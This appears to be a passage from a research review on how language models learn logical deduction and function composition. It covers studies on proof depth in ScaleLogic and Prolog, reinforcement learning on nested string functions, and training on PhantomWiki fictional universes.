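The researchers used five fragments of English. The simplest only places people in categories, while others add verbs ("every artist admires some beekeeper") or relative clauses. The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained transformers on random sets of 15 to 30 sentences and tested them on sets with different nouns and verbs. Average accuracy ranged from 74% to 94% and didn't follow the fragments' theoretical difficulty. It was 76% on the simplest fragment and 74% on the hardest, for which any general method needs exponential time in the worst case.

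The random sets were easier than they looked because most contradictions had short proofs. Even sets of 30 to 45 sentences were barely harder, since their contradictions still involved only about 3.6 sentences on average. Schlegel and colleagues therefore trained models on contradictions with longer proofs. The table shows accuracy in two of the fragments, where short proofs have at most 12 lines and long ones have at least 42.

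| Fragment | Training contradictions | Consistent sets | Short proofs | Long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Mostly easy | 61% | 98% | 84% |
| Categories | Hard | 57% | 68% | 100% |
| Categories and verbs | Mostly easy | 87% | 99% | 74% |
| Categories and verbs | Hard | 89% | 61% | 94% |

Models trained on hard contradictions did worse on easy ones, which we would not expect if they had learned to search for a contradiction. The 100% result is also less impressive than it looks, because the same model misclassified 43% of consistent sets as contradictory.

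To remove simple cues, the researchers built contradictions from chains of known length. They then made each set consistent by reversing one link, for example by changing "every artist is a beekeeper" to "every beekeeper is an artist", which keeps the word counts the same. One of the three models, RoBERTa, trained on chains of two to six links and got 96% right on chains of up to ten. It scored only 54% on random sets, although its training data had covered every type of contradiction in that fragment, so the balanced data had not taught it a general method.

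### Richer logic and deeper proofs

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the depth of proofs and the range of logical operators separately. Each problem in their test environment, ScaleLogic, lists facts and rules about people with nonsense properties, followed by four candidate conclusions. Every candidate starts with exactly one proof. For three of them, the program then breaks the proof by deleting a randomly chosen fact or rule, or by adding or removing a "not" in it.

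A model that checks only part of each proof would score much lower with four options than with two labels. If it checked half of the facts and rules behind each of four candidates and guessed among those in which it found no fault, it would score about 47%. The same effort would score 75% on a balanced true-or-false test. To reach 90% with four options, the model would have to check about 93% of each proof.

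The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, a method that other researchers have applied to nested functions. The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward only for the right final answer. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly as D^γ, where D is the depth of the proof. The exponent γ rose with each added operator:

| Operators | γ | Effect of doubling the depth |
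|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 1.05 | 2.1 times the steps |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| With "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| With "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| With "every" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

A chain of if-then rules is much like a chain of lookups, and each additional step added about the same difficulty. "And" requires the model to establish several conditions before it can apply a rule, while "or" requires it to follow or rule out each alternative. "Not" added little difficulty, probably because the model only had to track whether each statement was negated and never had to prove anything by contradiction.

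Longer prompts don't explain the differences between the exponents. If-then problems of depth 96 had about 3,000 tokens and took 80 training steps, while "every" problems of depth 8 had 744 tokens and took 98 steps. Adding the empty phrases "and True" and "or False" to if-then rules left the exponent almost unchanged. The order of the exponents is more certain than their exact values, because the researchers measured them over different depths, up to 96 for if-then rules and only 14 for "every", and mostly from single training runs.

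The exponent also depended on the depths of the training problems. With "and", it was 1.33 when the depth rose gradually, 1.70 when training mixed all depths up to the target, and 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest problems. This is further evidence that a curriculum can help even when a model writes out its steps, in contrast to the results of Mordig and colleagues on arithmetic and logic puzzles.

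With all operators, models could solve problems somewhat deeper than those in training, but accuracy fell to chance at about three times the training depth. Wang, Wang and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came with correct proofs. At depth eight, a theorem prover confirmed 95% of the statements in the model's written reasoning, and in 89% of correct responses the answer followed from statements the model had already made. The remaining 11% may include valid arguments that skipped a step or ruled out the other options.

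### Long deductions in Prolog

Proofs can also become long because each rule has several conditions, each with its own rules. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests existing models on such problems without training them. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. For example, `p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X).` means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X, and s holds for X. A model has to track which object goes in which position and which conditions it has already established.

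Each program came with one provable and one unprovable query. The researchers made the unprovable query by copying the facts for new objects and changing one fact. Always giving the same answer therefore scores exactly 50%. The eight models, released between February and April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, wrote out their reasoning. All did well on shallow proofs, but most were near chance beyond depth ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% right at depth 20.

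Many models increasingly answered "unprovable" as the proofs got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its 91% accuracy on the unprovable queries is therefore misleading on its own, and its reasoning named the missing fact in only 11% of those cases. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries and named the missing fact in 34 of them. It may have identified the missing fact more often than that, because OpenAI shows only a summary of the reasoning and 14 of the responses gave none.

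A complete proof at depth 22 also takes far more than 22 steps. A typical program at that depth has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and the proof needs all of them. Copying the program once would take about 62,000 tokens, and most of the models had an output limit of 64,000. The GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average, so they can't have written out a complete check. Their failures at this depth are therefore weak evidence about whether they could carry out each step correctly.

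In a smaller experiment, Al-Negheimish and colleagues separated the effect of proof depth from that of program length by asking four open models queries of different depths about the same programs, which had about 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy was 68% at depth ten, compared with 86% on queries that only required finding a fact. The models had scored 99% on these queries in the main experiment, where shallow queries came with short programs. Deeper proofs and longer programs therefore both made the task harder.

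## Reinforcement learning on nested functions and fictional universes

Most of the models so far learned by imitating supplied answers, but the model trained on ScaleLogic learned by reinforcement learning. In the version that most of the studies below use, the model makes several attempts at each question, and a program checks only the final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't require anyone to write out the intermediate steps, but if all 16 attempts are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question because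 every advantage is zero.

### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used this method to test whether a model that knows two functions can learn to compose them. They wrote 25 string functions with uninformative names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters and func_15 puts each letter in brackets, so func_15(func_16("too")) is "«t»«o»". Applying them in the opposite order gives "«t»«o»«o»".

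Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given the definition of one function and computed its output for a string of three to ten letters. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 resulting examples. From then on, prompts never included definitions, so the model had to apply functions such as func_16 from their names alone.

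The second stage used only some of the functions, and the tests used the others. The model wrote out its reasoning throughout. One version of the second stage rewarded correct answers to questions about single functions, and another rewarded correct answers to questions about two nested functions. A third used the same two-function questions but replaced reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly generates solutions and is then trained on the correct ones.

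| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rewards, two functions | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation of correct solutions, two functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but hardly helped with nested ones. The model trained this way on two nested functions also solved about 15% of queries that nested four, though it had never trained at that depth.

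Its accuracy still falls faster than we would expect from single-function errors. With 90% accuracy per function and independent errors, it should get 73% of three-function queries right. Part of the gap probably comes from string length, because several functions make their input longer. Two doublings turn ten letters into 40, far more than the first stage covered.

Some queries are also easier than their depth suggests, because three of the 25 functions duplicate others under a different name and one reverses the order of words, which leaves a single word unchanged. But the model rewarded for single functions got the same easier queries and still failed when three functions were nested, so they can't explain the difference.

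Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function queries by type of error. The models trained without rewards for composition ignored the nesting in more than half of their answers, for instance by analysing only one function. The model rewarded for composing two functions never did this, and most of its failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

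### A skill separate from the functions

If composition is a separate skill, it should also help with other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. They taught some models two-number puzzles by rejection fine-tuning, then trained them with reinforcement learning on string functions only.

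| Taught two-number puzzles | Rewards on string functions | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | About 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | About 20% |
| Yes | One and two functions | 35% |
| No | One and two functions | Failed |

A model can thus know the functions without being able to compose them, and practice in composing string functions doesn't help with puzzles whose basic steps the model hasn't learned. This is good evidence that knowing the basic steps and composing them are separate skills. It is less clear that composition itself carried over to Countdown. Training on two-function queries also rewards working through a longer problem without stopping early, which would help on Countdown too. On Countdown puzzles with four numbers, the best model reached only about 6%.

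Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that an expression's shape, as well as its length, affects how well models learn it. Models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They remained unreliable on expressions such as a − b / (c + d), where most of the operations are on the right. But they did generalise to expressions with more numbers and to shapes that weren't in the training data, so they weren't just repeating templates.

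Other studies support the finding that single skills are not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) had already reported that rewarding mathematical skills separately rarely helped models solve problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same in models from three families, using operations on data structures. A composed task might start from the list 1, 2, 3 and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from 0, so the result is 2, 5, 4, 3. Rewarding single operations gave little or no improvement on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions. Rewarding whole sequences improved performance on those sequences and generally on single operations too.

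### What the starting model leaves uncertain

Llama had already been trained on a lot of program code, where nested function calls are common, so it had almost certainly learned something about evaluating the inner function first. Yuan and colleagues could control what the model learned about their functions, but not what it had already learned about nesting.

The first stage may have hidden this knowledge. All 116,000 examples applied a single function, so a model could learn to apply one function and stop. That habit would explain why the model ignored the nesting. Rewards for two-function queries might then have removed the habit rather than taught the model to compose. Zhao and colleagues' models, which recovered after a few examples of a new sequence, may have had a similar problem. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with the definitions in the prompt would show how well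 it could compose them before the first stage.

### A universe of fictional people

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in an artificial world helps with real questions, which the string experiments leave open. They mainly used *PhantomWiki* (2025), a program that generates fictional universes. It builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child until the universe is large enough. It then gives people friends, jobs, hobbies and dates of birth, and writes a short encyclopedia-style article about each person.

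A recursive grammar generates the questions. In "Who is the child of X?", X can be a name, "the friend of Y" or "the person whose hobby is birdwatching", and Y can be expanded in the same way. A logic program computes the answer from the facts behind the articles. Suppose only Ivo likes birdwatching, his friends are Mara and Tess, Mara's child is Leo, and Tess's children are Finn and Otto. The answer to "Who is the child of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" is then Leo, Finn and Otto.

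These relations aren't strictly functions, because one person can have several friends. The reward is therefore the F1 score, which gives partial credit and penalises both missing and wrong names. For example, the answer "Leo, Finn" scores 0.8 if both names are correct but a third is missing.

Kabra and colleagues generated 34 universes of 25 people, with 330 questions each. They trained models on 31 universes, with about 10,000 questions in total, and tested them on the other three. Questions took one to nine steps, and each step required a different article. All 25 articles were in the prompt, so the models had to find and combine facts but did not need to remember them. In separate runs, they trained models on 10,000 arithmetic word problems, family-relationship puzzles or puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

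They then tested the models on five sets of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia or Wikidata, such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each prompt included the relevant passages and some irrelevant ones. The main experiments used four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Training on fictional universes raised the F1 score of the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131%. These gains are relative to low original scores, which were 0.36, 0.37 and 0.14 on three of the test sets.

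### Learning the skill or the answer format

A model can also score badly because it doesn't put its answer where the scoring program looks for it. Kabra and colleagues checked this by training models with a reward based only on format. The table shows F1 scores before and after this training.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
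| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Much of the last model's apparent improvement in reasoning could come from learning the format, but this explains almost none of the improvement in Qwen3-0.6B. Kabra and colleagues say the same of Qwen3-1.7B, but the format reward alone raised its HotpotQA score by 0.05, compared with 0.07 for full training on arithmetic problems.

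Other results support a real improvement in reasoning. The models got better at questions about the unseen universes for every number of reasoning steps. Their written reasoning on real questions also contained the correct intermediate answers more often, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

It is less certain that the transferred skill is "knowledge composition", as Kabra and colleagues call it. Training on arithmetic and on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars also improved scores on real questions. That might be because all these tasks involve chaining steps, or because the models learned to read long prompts more carefully. Training on one-step questions alone, as Yuan and colleagues did in their single-function condition, would help distinguish these explanations.

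Imitation transferred less well than reinforcement learning here too. After learning from worked solutions to the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-0.6B solved 77% of new ones, compared with 65% after reinforcement learning. But its F1 score on HotpotQA was lower after imitation (0.40) than after reinforcement learning (0.48).

The benefits were less consistent for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started from higher scores. Because memory was limited, these models got fewer attempts per question during training, so their size may not explain the weaker results. Training on real questions worked better than training on fictional ones, but fictional universes cost almost nothing to produce and come with reliable answers.

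### New compositions or more frequent ones

Critics of reinforcement learning argue that it mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce occasionally. Their main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. On many benchmarks, the original model's pass@k catches up with the trained model's as k grows.

Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern with one and two functions but the opposite with more than two. With five functions, the trained model's lead over the first-stage model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They consider this clear evidence of a new skill.

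A growing lead is weaker evidence than that, because it would also appear if training made a very rare success more common. Suppose training raises the success rate on a question from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 100. The lead is then about 1 percentage point with one attempt and about 90 with 1,000, but it disappears with 100,000. The successes weren't all that rare either, since accuracy on three functions was already about 5% before the second stage.

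*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids some of this uncertainty by training a transformer from scratch on known data, in which symbols are rewritten according to simple rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first and then stalled, much as it did with string functions.

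Two studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning did not produce composition in models that had none to start with. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with renamed numbers. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five linked parts if supervised training had included problems with two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

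In the same study, reinforcement learning taught a model to choose between methods it already knew. Some problems gave the result of a calculation, and the model had to find the starting number. A model that had learned only to work forwards solved 10.7% of the longer problems of this kind before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. A model that had learned to work both forwards and backwards, but chose between them at random, improved from 27.1% to 94.1%.

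Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked models to write programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. They distinguished reducible examples, which a single operation could replace, from irreducible ones. Mirroring a grid both ways, for instance, is reducible because it is the same as rotating the grid by 180 degrees. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on reducible examples found a correct two-step program for 0.6% of test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 18.3% when trained on irreducible examples. Reinforcement learning after single-step examples alone gave 0%. After two-step examples, it added 2.1 percentage points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more, and accuracy on three- and four-step problems stayed flat.

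Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed occasionally, which probably explains much of the disagreement. If a model is right once in ten attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 81% of the time. If it is right once in 1,000, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time, so training rarely has a correct answer to reward. Yuan and colleagues rewarded two-function queries, which their model could sometimes answer, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with queries of three or more parts. The models also differed in size, so it would be useful to test whether starting with two-part queries helps Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model.

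This doesn't explain why Ma and Anand saw no progress beyond two steps, since some of their models had already learned to compose. The likely reason is that their task requires search, which is much harder to learn than following longer instructions. A nested string query lists its functions in order, so the model only has to carry them out, whereas a grid problem shows inputs and outputs, and the model has to discover which operations connect them. There are up to 119² = 14,161 two-step programs and almost 1.7 million three-step ones.

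Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, returned to the string functions and trained the model on composed examples before reinforcement learning. After supervised training on three-step solutions, the model solved 4.8% of new four-step queries. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on three-step queries raised it to 42.6%. In another experiment, accuracy rose more on three-step combinations the model had never trained on (from 22% to 55%) than on familiar ones (from 83% to 98%).

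Kong and colleagues also withheld eight functions from reinforcement learning. The model did worse on queries that used them. Practising those functions singly didn't help much with deeper queries, but practising them in compositions did. So the skill that Yuan and colleagues found carries over to isolated functions only in part. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes more broadly that a model may still learn to solve a problem it has never solved if it already has the necessary parts, though the negative results show that having the parts isn't always enough.
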